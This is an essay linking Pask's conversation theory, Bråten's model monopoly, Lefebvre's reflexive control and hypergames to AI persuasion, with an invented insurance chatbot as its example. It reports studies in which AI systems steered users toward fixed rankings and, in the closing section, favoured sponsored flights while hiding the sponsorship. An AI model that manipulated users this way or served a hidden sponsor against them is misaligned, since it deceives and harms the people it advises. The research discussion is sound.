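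In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let both sender and receiver learn from their payoffs for up to ten million rounds, and the programs did settle down. At intermediate biases, the messages were about as informative as in the best or second-best equilibrium, and they became less informative as the bias grew. The difference from the later study may come from experimentation, which fades out in Condorelli and Furlan's programs but never stops entirely in Calvano's sender, or from how quickly the receiver adapts.

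Earlier research on learned communication mostly used neural networks with shared rewards. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes a typical set-up, in which one network is given an object and sends a string of symbols to another. The second network has to pick that object out of several, and both get a reward if it succeeds. The symbols mean nothing at first and acquire a use over many rounds of training.

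Researchers had less success when the networks' interests differed. Senders can then choose messages that serve only themselves, which leaves receivers with little reason to pay attention. The 2020 survey describes a game in which agents had to agree on how to split something between them. Agents learned to make real use of the language channel when each received the total reward of both. The same channel was less useful to selfish agents, so a shortage of symbols can't explain the difference.

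### What is left of Pask's agreement

Pask thought that conversation leads to agreement, and in the insurance customer's case he could still be right about agreement on meaning. She and the program could pass every teachback on the three grades. She could explain why "high" begins at €14,000, and the program could confirm that she had understood. The laboratory results suggest that people would often tell her more than the theory predicts. But in these models, what she can believe depends on the size of the bias, and she can't reduce the bias by understanding the program better.

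His own examples avoid this difficulty because the listener can test what the speaker says instead of taking it on trust. If B tells A that cutting a cylinder straight across gives a circle, A can cut one and look. Even if B were a competitor who wanted to mislead A, A would soon notice that the lids didn't fit.

The insurance program could partly share its concept of *t* in this way. It could teach her to list her belongings, look up what they would cost to replace, and leave out what her savings would cover. She would not have to trust the program for the steps she can carry out herself. The rest depends on facts that only the program has, such as how often pipes burst in buildings like hers. If those facts determine the result, she can understand the figure of €12,300 perfectly and still learn only that she needs between €4,000 and €14,000 of cover.

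## What happens when one partner models the other far better?

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the program has facts that the customer lacks, but the two are equally good at predicting each other. A person chatting with a program that has learned from millions of earlier conversations is in a weaker position than that customer, because the program may predict her replies better than she can predict its messages.

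Stein Bråten described this kind of inequality in human organisations in *Model Monopoly and Communication* (1973), which criticised plans to make organisations more democratic simply by giving people more opportunities to communicate. Suppose a firm's employees win a seat on the board, and their representative gets the same 200-page binder as the finance director. The director uses it to update forecasts he already has, while the representative may learn little from it. Bråten expected that opening up communication in this way could leave the gap in influence unchanged, or even widen it.

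### A system with a model and a system without one

Bråten, in *Models as resources [for power and simulation of mind]*, sets out the full argument, which begins with a simple system called Beta. Beta has goals and a set of actions, and it relies on feedback alone, like the gunner who corrects his aim after every miss.

A second system, Alpha, has everything Beta has and one more component, R, which is a model of how its actions change its surroundings. Alpha proceeds in four steps:

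1. R predicts the result of a possible action.
2. Alpha compares the prediction with its goal and drops the action if the two don't match.
3. Alpha carries out an action that passes and observes what really happens.
4. Alpha compares the real result with the prediction and corrects R.

When an action fails, Beta learns only that it failed, while Alpha also learns how far its model was off and so improves its next predictions. Bråten holds that Alpha is better off even if R is misleading at first. This slightly overstates Alpha's advantage. A gunner with a wrong range table may rule out the correct elevation without trying it, though Alpha at least has a way to find the mistake.

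More data would not help Beta catch up, because without a model it can't tell which data matter. Bråten thinks a large supply could overload it.

Bråten then replaces Beta with a participant that has a model, but a weaker one than Alpha's. One model is **stronger** than another for a set of events if it can describe or predict every event in the set that the other can, and some that the other cannot. The **model-strong** Alpha and its **model-weak** partner give each other free access to all their information. Alpha can immediately use anything its partner offers, while the partner can use what Alpha offers only as far as its own model allows. Both improve, but Alpha improves faster, and Bråten expects the weaker partner to come gradually under Alpha's control.

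### Learning a model that the other has outgrown

According to Bråten, Alpha's control is complete when the weaker partner adopts a model that Alpha developed earlier. Alpha can then simulate even its partner's simulations.

Suppose the insurance program teaches the customer the rule that extra cover is worth buying if its yearly price is less than a tenth of the loss it covers. The program used this rule itself until its operator added figures on how often each kind of loss happens. The customer learns the rule, explains it back and tries it out. Insurance against a burst pipe adds €90 a year to the basic policy and covers a loss of €5,000, so she takes it. The premium policy costs another €180 and covers a €250 screen, so she turns it down.

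The program can test any offer against her rule before sending it. If it describes the premium policy as covering "up to €2,000 of accidental damage a year", a tenth of the loss is €200, and by her rule she should buy. Unlike her model, the program's newer model includes the fact that customers like her claim about €80 a year for small accidents. The program can predict that she won't look for this figure, because her rule doesn't use it, so it doesn't need to lie or put the figure behind a password.

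By Pask's standard, the two agree on the meaning of "worth buying", and she could pass any teachback on the rule. This agreement makes her predictable. One partner can therefore dominate the other by reaching a shared concept with them, without a breakdown in the conversation or a command that anyone could object to. Lefebvre used the term "reflexive control" for leading someone to a decision by supplying the premises.

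Bråten's argument includes no claim about what Alpha wants. A physiotherapist may teach a patient a simplified rule about when to rest, then use that rule to predict when he will overdo things. She controls him in the same sense that the program controls the customer, and her control helps him recover sooner.

### When does open exchange narrow the gap?

Bråten expects the gap to grow but doesn't prove that it will. There are many counterexamples in everyday teaching. A parent may beat a child at noughts and crosses for some weeks, but once the child knows the right reply to every move, all their games end in a draw, even if the parent is a mathematician.

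Noughts and crosses runs out of things to learn, and a small calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of the events in some subject that a participant can predict. Someone who can predict a lot gets more out of the next message, as Bråten says, but also has less left to learn. So let *p* grow at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). If we choose the length of a round suitably, the ratio of what a participant can predict to what it can't, *p*/(1 − *p*), doubles every round. With invented starting points of 20 and 5 per cent:

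| Round | Stronger partner predicts | Weaker partner predicts | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| 2 | 50% | 17% | 33 |
| 3 | 67% | 30% | 37 |
| 4 | 80% | 46% | 34 |
| 6 | 94% | 77% | 17 |
| 8 | 98% | 93% | 5 |

The gap grows for three rounds, as Bråten expects, although both partners learn by the same rule. After that it closes. A reformer who measured the effect of open meetings after two rounds and one who measured it after eight would reach opposite conclusions.

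The child at noughts and crosses needs to know only the board, but when the participants in a conversation predict each other, the subject keeps growing and the gap between them need not close. When the customer learns a new rule, the program has something new to predict about her, and when the program updates its model, she has more to predict about it.

In some exchanges, each partner can predict things the other can't. A cardiologist knows more about a patient's heart than the patient does, but the patient knows which pills he has been skipping. By Bråten's definition, neither is model-strong with respect to the whole treatment, and both can gain from talking. The insurance customer also starts out this way, because only she knows her savings and what she keeps in the flat. But she tells the program about both in the first five minutes, while the claims database stays on the operator's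 server. An exchange can therefore create the kind of inequality that Bråten's argument assumes at the start.

### Model monopolies and how to end them

Bråten calls it a **model monopoly** when everyone in a conversation accepts only one participant's model. His main example is economic planning in Norway after the Second World War, which *The third position* traces to the economist Ragnar Frisch. Frisch had taught many of the people who later ran the statistics office and the ministry responsible for economic policy. During the war he held seminars in the Grini camp for fellow prisoners, several of whom became leaders of the post-war government. The ministry then used his model to steer the economy, and the statistics office collected data in the model's terms. Once, when a parliamentary committee was unsure how Frisch defined a key term, it cabled him in London and resumed work only when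 the chairman could read out his answer.

The cable is weaker evidence than Bråten suggests, because it is sensible to ask a man what he means by his own term. The statistics are better evidence, because an office that collects only the figures a model requires is unlikely to find figures that contradict it. Bråten reports that after the international downturn of the 1970s the planners carried on for a while as if the model still held, and that it took outsiders to notice the change.

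Bråten derives submission to a monopoly from two postulates. The first is a version of a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which says that efficient control of something requires a representation of it. The second is that people in conversation try to use models of whatever they are talking about, including each other. A model-weak participant will therefore try to adopt the models the other participant offers. Bråten concludes that the better the model-weak participant succeeds at this, the more the other controls him.

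There is a gap in this derivation. The first postulate makes a model necessary for control, but the conclusion needs a model to be enough. An astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second and can't delay it. To control the weaker partner, the stronger one also needs something to which he responds, and Bråten's conditions for a monopoly supply it, above all the fourth. Each condition also suggests a way out:

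| Condition | Way to end it | What the insurance customer could do |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger partner has defined a stable subject | Redraw its boundaries so that the limits of the model show | Ask whether to put €180 a year into savings, instead of which policy to buy |
| The conversation excludes other points of view | Let in rival sources of knowledge | Consult a consumer association |
| All the knowledge rests on the stronger partner's premises | Develop knowledge on one's own premises, if need be by breaking off the conversation for a while | List what has broken in the flat over the past five years and what it cost |
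| The weaker partner accepts the stronger one as the source of valid answers | Become aware of the conditions that encourage this, and of one's own wish to conform | Notice that she has been asking a seller how much she needs |

The remedy in the third row comes from the 1973 article, which calls for the less influential to develop their own models independently. This remedy takes the most work. Letting in rival sources is easier, but it helps only if the sources are independent of each other. Two comparison websites that use the same claims data will repeat the same omission.

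Bråten thinks a monopoly can arise even in what Habermas called the ideal speech situation, where only the better argument counts. If one side has supplied all the terms, arguments are judged in those terms. Two family therapists, Harlene Anderson and Harold Goolishian, pointed out that a single perspective isn't always a problem, and Bråten later accepted this correction. For example, a country rebuilding its economy after an occupation may do better with one tolerable plan than with four good ones.

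### The dispute over power in family therapy

Bråten assumes that one participant can control another. Family therapists who used the same cybernetics argued for decades about whether this makes sense. Gregory Bateson, who had studied escalating couplings in New Guinea, rejected power as an explanation of human behaviour. Jay Haley, who joined Bateson's research project in the early 1950s, came to see power and control as central to therapy. Carr (2011), in *Power and influence in systemic consultation*, describes them as disagreeing about whether the concept of power helps explain problems in human systems.

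Bateson's argument rested on circular causality. In Mc.Conaghy and Cottone's account, *La perspectiva sistémica de la violencia*, a man who seems to have power over others depends on information he constantly receives from outside, and he reacts to events as much as he causes them. Bateson concluded that one-way power may not exist. He also thought believing in it was dangerous, because the belief confirms itself when everyone holds it and leads people to wreck the systems they live in. *Anthropology of Power*, a text that circulated online as an article by Bateson, adds that nothing supports the analogy between social power and the power engineers measure in watts. Flemons (1989), in *Consensus/Dissensus*, sided with Bateson and proposed "consensus" and "dissensus" as replacements for "power".

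The dispute became bitter when it turned to domestic violence. According to the feminist critic Bograd, the usual systemic approach assumed that violence helps maintain the family as a system and that every member is equally active in keeping the pattern going. She found little logical or empirical support for the idea that women provoke men into abusing them, and considered a theory biased if it implicates a beaten woman or excuses a violent man. *An Ecosystemic View of Family Violence* (1989) replied that simply blaming the "victimizer" is also a trap because, like blaming the victim, it separates abuser and abused. However, a woman whose partner has injured her may need to be separated from him.

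Paul Dell looked for a compromise in 1989. He conceded that people cannot distinguish power, violence, abusers or victims using the systemic view. But he argued that they can do so in their own experience, where one event leads to the next in a line. He read Bateson as describing how systems are, and the feminists as describing how people perceive them.

This concedes too much, since a circular description can include unequal influence. In the room with two heaters, each heater affects the temperature and the temperature affects each heater, so the description is circular in Bateson's sense. Yet while both heaters can still adjust, the person's preference counts for one tenth of the resulting temperature and the program's for nine tenths. Bateson was right that the program doesn't control the room on its own, but it still has more influence than the person, and the equation for the loop shows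 how much more. One could look for unequal influence in a couple by asking who changes their plans when the other is in a bad mood, and what happens to each of them if they leave.

It also matters which system the loop describes. McConaghy and Cottone compare the systemic view with the balance between leopards and gazelles, in which leopards starve if they kill too many gazelles, and gazelles outgrow their food supply if too many escape. This balance holds for the populations but does not help an individual gazelle that is caught. They say therapists may study how a relationship contributes to a problem but should treat violence as unacceptable on moral grounds, which they do not expect systems theory to provide.

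### Does power rest on obedience?

Maturana argued instead that if outside events only trigger changes in a system, no system can instruct another. A manager can give an order, but whether it leads to work or a resignation depends on the employee. Maturana concluded that power rests on obedience and disappears when people stop obeying.

In *Prologue*, Bråten says that a model monopoly comes from someone accepting another's distinctions as the only valid ones, not from people with a will to power imposing their view of reality on others. His example is Leibniz, who lived some two thousand years after Aristotle and so could not have been pressured by him. According to Bertrand Russell, Leibniz found mistakes in Aristotle's logic but respected Aristotle too much to believe it, and assumed that the mistakes were his own.

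The claim that power rests on obedience fits coercion less well. The baker who pays the gang €100 every Friday does obey it, and in principle he could refuse, because the gang can't move his hand to open the till. But it can burn down his shop without his obedience. By deciding what happens if he refuses, the gang makes it likely that he will pay. The claim is true in a sense, but it doesn't explain why he obeys the gang and not the next stranger who asks him for €100.

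Influence that nobody notices is a harder case. It isn't obedience, because obeying an order requires knowing that there is one. In the Washington group's third experiment, participants moved towards the machine's optimum while trying to make a bar smaller, and no one told them where to go. Noticing part of the influence may not protect people either. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI system argued for a ranking that had been fixed in advance, regardless of what the participant preferred. It used selective comparisons, suggested criteria that favoured its ranking, and kept repeating its reasons. Participants clearly noticed that it was using information about their situation, but their rankings still moved towards the system's. They may not have recognised the personalisation as a means of persuasion, and "obedience" is the wrong word for their response too.

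### AI systems against expert persuaders

Experiments on persuasion can measure AI systems' advantage over people in conversation and partly explain it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. They didn't learn whether the persuader was a person or one of several leading language models. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

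The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. Apart from the randomly chosen online workers, all the groups below competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The effects are in points on the scale, compared with the control group:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
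| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. This resembles Bråten's weaker partner with free access to the stronger one's resources, except that the AI was not learning from the debaters. The gap between the debaters and the AI, measured in the same experiment, shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points rather than growing, although the debaters' improvement of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance.

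The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over them fell to 0.0 points. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

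A simple application of Bråten doesn't easily explain this. The slowed-down AI ran on the same kinds of model and could presumably predict people's reactions about as well as before, yet it had no lead over the coached debaters. Bråten's remark about overload fits the result better. At the median conversation length of 14 minutes, 37 claims come to one about every 23 seconds, and few people have a model of immigration policy or rail ownership that can sort claims that fast. But Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

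### Does it help to know the listener?

If Bråten's mechanism were at work, an AI system should persuade better when it knows more about the person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons. Others had training that also drew on details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no version added more than 1 point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

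The same experiments contain a closer match to Bråten's component R. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the listener's opinion most. Like Alpha, it tried out its actions internally before carrying them out. This raised the effect by 2.32 points with two openly available language models, and by about 0.63 points with models that their developers had already tuned heavily.

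The selected replies also contained more factual claims, about 1.15 extra per conversation for the open models. In these experiments, each additional claim was associated with an average increase of 0.30 points, so the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing different instructions to the models. Still, it suggests that predicting the listener's reaction helps, and that a model of how people in general respond may contribute more than information about the particular listener.

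*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting, and mentions an analysis in which it was the most effective strategy. The political experiments also gave the models very little information about each person, only an opinion, a few sentences of reasons and some demographic details. A system that had answered a person's mail for a year would have a much more detailed model of them. Bråten's prediction concerns continuing exchanges, while most of the evidence so far comes from single conversations of about ten minutes with strangers.

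The 2026 experiments modestly support his remedy of developing one's own knowledge. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

Most of the change in opinion also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero. But people make some decisions before the effect fades. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children straight after the chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it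 by 21.3 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation, but the charity kept the earlier gifts. Similarly, an insurance customer signs on the day of the conversation, and her policy renews every January.

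## Which cybernetic models include an opponent?

Bråten's argument is the same whether the stronger partner is a physiotherapist or a seller. Norbert Wiener thought it mattered a great deal whether the other side is trying to win, and several later cyberneticians included opponents in their models.

### Wiener's two devils

In *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter of his popular book on cybernetics and society, Wiener describes scientists as playing a game against disorder and asks what kind of devil they face. The Manichaean devil, named after a religion whose followers believed in an independent evil power, is determined to win. He keeps his policy secret and changes it as soon as we begin to work it out. The Augustinian devil, named after the saint who thought evil was only an absence of good, is a measure of our own weakness. Finding him out may take all our resources, but once we have, he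 doesn't change the rules to confuse us again.

Wiener held that nature is Augustinian, meaning that it does not act as an opponent. A physicist can spend years on an experiment without fearing that nature will discover his method and change its policy. Mistakes also do him less harm, so the quality of his work depends on his best moments, while a chess player depends more on his worst, because an alert opponent will punish a single slip. Wiener thought scientists were easy to dupe in war and politics because they were used to regarding their opponent as honourable.

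The cylinder in Pask's circle example is Augustinian because it will go on giving circles after A learns why a straight cut gives one. A seller can be Manichaean. If customers learn to ignore the label "most popular", a seller who watches the sales figures will drop it and try another.

Wiener had met this problem during the Second World War, when he designed a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be a few moments later, so that gunners could aim there. According to Cabinet's *Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview with the historian Peter Galison, the device's success depended partly on the kind of pilot Wiener imagined. Statistical methods can handle a pilot who dodges out of habit, but if he learns how the device predicts and turns the other way, data about his past flights can mislead the gunners.

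A machine can change its tactics, as the Manichaean devil does, without malice. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes draughts programs that periodically analysed the record of past games and adjusted how they evaluated positions, keeping the weightings that went with winning. After 10 to 20 hours, they could beat the people who had programmed them, and tricks that had worked against them earlier might fail.

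The article is best known for Wiener's warning that if we use a machine we can't stop in time, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. The damage requires both a badly chosen goal and slow feedback, since an owner who checked the warehouse every week would lose only a week's worth of bottles.

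Wiener expected such results wherever two very different agents work for a common purpose but communicate incompletely about that purpose. The bottle factory is therefore like the program that misreads "fully covered", and a better explanation would help. But Wiener also argues that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together, although slaveholders wanted both in their slaves. He supposes that clever Greek slaves often dominated their duller Roman masters. Such a slave probably understood his master's wishes very well, so stating them more clearly would not have helped the master.

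### Ashby's table

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cybernetician, described regulation in 1956 as a game between D, the disturbance, and R, the regulator. D picks a row of a table. R sees which row it is and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome. *Ashby Ch 11 — Requisite Variety*, a modern rewrite of his chapter, gives this table:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
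| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

Suppose R's target is outcome a. It responds to 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and always succeeds. It could force b or c just as easily. Ashby concluded that a perfect regulator gives whoever sets its target complete control of the outcome. So we can't tell from how well the insurance program works whether the operator has set it to find the best fit or the highest commission.

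Now take away column γ. R can still get a from rows 1 and 2, but row 3 offers only c or b. In general, if no outcome appears twice in the same column, D has *r* moves and R has *c* moves, R can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. Here that is 3/2, so there must be at least two. Ashby measured variety by the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction:

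V(outcomes) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

This is the **law of requisite variety**. Only more variety in R's responses can further reduce the variety of outcomes. Ashby's phrase was "only variety can destroy variety". *The Law of Requisite Variety* also subtracts a term *K* for passive protection, such as a tortoise's shell, which works without any response. Ashby pointed out that the law is a fact about rectangular tables, so no invention or experiment could overturn it.

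The law holds whatever D is, whether gusts of wind or an enemy. An opponent who wants to stop R affects how often R succeeds:

| R's situation | D moves by chance | D plays to stop R |
|---|---|---|
| R sees the row and has all three columns | 100% | 100% |
| R sees the row but has no column γ | 67% (rows equally likely) | 0% |
| R can't see the row and always plays β | 80% (if row 1 comes up 80% of the time) | 0% |
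| R can't see the row and picks one of three columns at random | 33% | 33% |

Without column γ, an opponent picks row 3 every time, so R never gets a, even though R has as many moves as before and the law sets the same limit. When R can't see D's move, it can exploit a pattern in the weather by always playing β, but an opponent who notices will switch to row 2 or 3. R can protect itself by choosing at random, but it then gives up most of its success against the weather. Wiener, following the mathematician John von Neumann, similarly explains that a poker player bluffs partly so that the others can't be certain he won't.

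An opponent can also add rows to the table by making new moves. For example, a seller might introduce an insurance policy with new exclusions every January, and the customer would then need a new response each time.

Ashby knew that his table had the same form as the payoff table in game theory, and he called cybernetics and game theory the foundations of a theory of how to get one's own way. He also sketched a machine in which several regulators compete for different goals, but he gave it only a few paragraphs and remarked that he had not explicitly considered such competition before.

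### Reflexive control

Ashby's regulator responds after the disturbance, D, has moved. Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet mathematical psychologist who later moved to the United States, studied how to get an opponent to choose the move one wants, which he called **reflexive control**. Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, quotes him defining it as a process by which one enemy transmits to another "the reasons or bases for making decisions". The opponent then uses these to make his own decision.

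In the theory, each side has a picture of the situation that includes the other side, and the other side's picture includes the first. The Russian colonel S. Leonenko counted the layers of these nested pictures as degrees of "reflex". Suppose the two lid makers, A and B, bid for an order that would cost either of them €1,000 to fill, and the lower price wins. A usually asks €1,300 and B €1,250.

- **Degree 0:** A ignores B and asks €1,300.
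- **Degree 1:** A assumes that B will ask his usual €1,250 without thinking about A, and asks €1,240.
- **Degree 2:** A assumes that B expects A to ask the usual €1,300 and will undercut this with €1,290. A asks €1,280, on the basis of A's view of B's view of A.

Thomas writes that, under the theory, the side with the higher degree is more likely to win. This holds only if A is right about B. If B just asks his usual €1,250, A loses at degree 2 but would have won at degree 1. Wiener similarly thought that, in chess, looking for the best policy at all levels at once led only to confusion. He recommended studying the opponent's record, as Admiral Nelson had done before attacking fleets he knew were less experienced.

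Up to this point A has only predicted what B will do. In reflexive control, A also supplies a premise:

1. A leaves an invoice for stainless steel on the metal press that the two share.
2. B reads it and concludes that A will make the lids from stainless steel, which would raise A's costs to €1,200 and A's price to €1,500.
3. B decides to ask €1,490.
4. A, who expected this, asks €1,480 and wins the order, earning €200 more than with the bid of €1,280.

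B has reasoned sensibly from what he saw. The invoice may be genuine, if A bought the steel for another job. SOFREP, a military news site, quotes Lefebvre as writing in 1984 that predetermining someone's decision sometimes requires sending "true information". A only has to hide why the invoice is there. If B suspects a trick and asks €1,290 after all, A loses the order.

In both reflexive control and teachback, A builds a model of B's model and checks it against what B says or does. Teachback aims to correct any mistake this reveals, but in reflexive control A leaves B's mistake uncorrected and benefits from it. Teachback could even help A do this. If B remarks that stainless steel must be pushing up A's prices, A learns that the trick has worked and only has to agree.

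Soviet and Russian officers turned reflexive control into practical advice. Thomas describes their main task as finding the weak point in the enemy's "filter", the knowledge and habits a commander uses to separate useful information from useless. Major General M. D. Ionov listed four methods: putting the enemy under pressure, giving him false information, interfering with how he decides, and changing how much time he has. Changing the time doesn't require a false belief. If an insurance discount really does expire at midnight, a customer may understand the offer correctly but have no time to do the arithmetic. Leonenko thought computers could make reflexive control harder, because they help the other side process data and recognize the attempt.

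There is little evidence that reflexive control works. Many of the military examples are interpretations made after the event. Some Russians regard the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, as a classic case, in which the United States led the Soviet Union to exhaust itself by trying to keep up. But Soviet leaders could have spent the same money for reasons of their own. To tell which happened, we would need to know what they believed and how American messages had changed those beliefs.

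Chotikul (1986) called *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, her report for the American military, "a preliminary study". Some later writers have not made reflexive control theory easier to test. In *Reflexive Control, between legend and reality*, Saíz Lasheras objects that some of them confuse it with "hybrid war" and the "Gerasimov doctrine".

Lefebvre also proposed a formal model of the mind, in which people compute images of themselves and others automatically, without telling themselves "I think that he thinks". In *Fast Reflexion*, he acknowledged that experimental evidence for this had begun to appear only recently, although he had published the hypothesis sixteen years earlier. He takes Hughes and Cutting's (1999) work on children to show that the ability to imagine other minds doesn't depend on verbal development. Even if he is right,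 this supports only the claim that the process is automatic. It doesn't test his equations or show that one person can steer another by planting premises.

*Mathematical Models of Informational and Strategic Reflexion* (Novikov and Chkhartishvili, 2014) surveys work that restates these ideas in game theory. The restatement makes the assumptions clearer but does not test them experimentally. The laboratory games on cheap talk come closer to testing Leonenko's degrees, since some economists explain the games' results by how many steps ahead people think. The Washington group's third experiment does not test reflexive control, because the machine steered people without supplying any premises.

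### Players who see different games

After reading the invoice, B is bidding against a rival with costs of €1,200 in a contest that doesn't exist. In 1977, Peter Bennett, a British operational researcher, proposed a way to represent such situations. Game theorists usually assume that all the players know the same table. In Bennett's **hypergames**, each player has a subjective game based on their own perceptions (Trencsenyi, 2025). The players may disagree about who is taking part, which moves are possible or what the outcomes are worth. *Hypergame Theory* emphasises that one player can outmanoeuvre another who has misunderstood the game, whether by accident or because of deception.

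The simplest two-player hypergame consists of *G*A, the game A believes they are playing, and *G*B, the game B believes they are playing. The analyst works out what A would do in *G*A and what B would do in *G*B, then looks up the result of these moves in the real game.

Suppose a buyer offers the lid makers an order too large for either of them alone. To fill it together, each must commit by turning away his or her regular customers for a month. If only one commits, the other can serve some of those customers, and how many depends on the size of the workshop. A's workshop is small, as both of them know. The profits, in thousands of euros, are:

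| A | B | A's profit | B's profit if his workshop is small | B's profit if his workshop is large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | Commits | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Commits | Holds back | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Holds back | Commits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 2 | 2 | 2 |

**Better understanding can remove a conflict.** B's workshop is small, but A believes it is large. A thinks B does better by holding back whatever A does, earning €6,000 instead of €4,000 if A commits, and €2,000 instead of nothing if A holds back. So A holds back, and B, who expects this, does the same. Each earns €2,000. If A looked round B's workshop, they could both commit and earn €4,000 each. They would still have to trust each other, because neither wants to be the only one who commits.

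A believes B's large workshop is small and trusts B's promise to commit, so A turns away the regular customers. B holds back, serves those customers himself and earns €6,000, while A earns nothing. Until then, the two may have got on very well. If A had seen the workshop in time, A would have held back too, and each would have earned €2,000. Understanding would have protected A, but it would also have cost B €4,000 and turned a friendly negotiation into open rivalry.

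A can't tell these cases apart by asking B about his workshop, because B would say it was small in either case. Even if it is small, B earns more when A commits, whatever B does, so A can't rely on his promise. Visiting the workshop is more reliable, because a second floor full of machines is hard to hide.

If both sides already understand the game in the same way, as the landlord and the tenant may in their rent dispute, comparing their views of it will not end the conflict.

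### Comparison with conversation theory

| Model | Are goals represented? | Can a participant deceive? | Can concepts change during the exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wiener's opponent** | Yes, but only in words: the opponent wants to win | Yes, by bluffing and hiding a policy | Policies can change, but Wiener gives no account of how concepts do |
| **Ashby's table** | R has a target, and D needs no goal | No, because R sees D's move and both know the table | No, because the table is fixed |
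| **Reflexive control** | Yes, each side has its own | Yes, by supplying premises, true or false | The opponent's picture changes, in the direction the controller chooses |
| **Hypergames** | Yes, as payoffs that each player may see differently | Yes, if one player causes or uses another's mistake | A player can switch to another game, but the analyst has to write it down first |
| **Conversation theory** | As topics of conversation, without payoffs | People can, but the notation has no way to record it | Yes, this is the theory's main subject |

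Conversation theory does better than the others in the last column. When A discovers that B's workshop is large, A switches from one column of the payoff table to another that was already there. In Pask's example, by contrast, A learns a way of making circles that A had never thought of.

The insurance customer's case needs a model that can represent both agreement on meaning and competing interests. When she types "fully covered", she hasn't decided exactly what it means, and the operator earns more from some meanings than from others. Suppose that by the end of the chat she and the program both take the phrase to mean cover for any loss that would reduce her savings at all, and she buys the premium policy. To write this as a hypergame, an analyst would have to decide how much she values each policy before she had worked out what she wanted. Pask's notation can record the meaning they arrived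 at, but not what the operator gained from it.

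## Do AI systems show understanding without shared goals?

The insurance program is invented, but in 2026 several research groups put real language models in a similar position. They gave a model a user to advise and a second aim that conflicted with the user's interest. When such a model gives bad advice, it may have misread what the user needs, or it may have understood the need and recommended something else. The advice looks the same either way, so researchers have to vary the conditions. If a fuller description of the need improves the advice, the model had probably misunderstood. If the advice improves without any new information about the need, for example because the operator has dropped its commission, the model could presumably have given the better answer before.

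### Advisers with a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models play a flight-booking assistant. In instructions hidden from the user, the travel company suggested favouring certain airlines but did not require it. The model then received two flight options that differed mainly in price, with the sponsored one costing almost twice as much. The researchers drew the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a general bias towards some brand can't explain the results.

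Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 per cent of the time, GPT-5.1 50 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 per cent. On average, the models recommended it to 64 per cent of users whose details suggested a good income and to 49 per cent of those who seemed poor. An extra €700 hurts a poor traveller more, so the models' advice did respond to how much the expense would hurt the user. Newer models have since replaced these and may behave differently.

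In a second experiment, the user had chosen the cheaper airline and asked the assistant to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative 88 per cent of the time, and Grok 4.1 did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when models raised the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65 per cent of cases on average, and they left out the price in 21 per cent. Grok 4.1 Fast also described the sponsored flight more favourably about 95 per cent of the time. Because the sponsors were chosen at random, the sponsored flight could have merited the more favourable description at most half the time.

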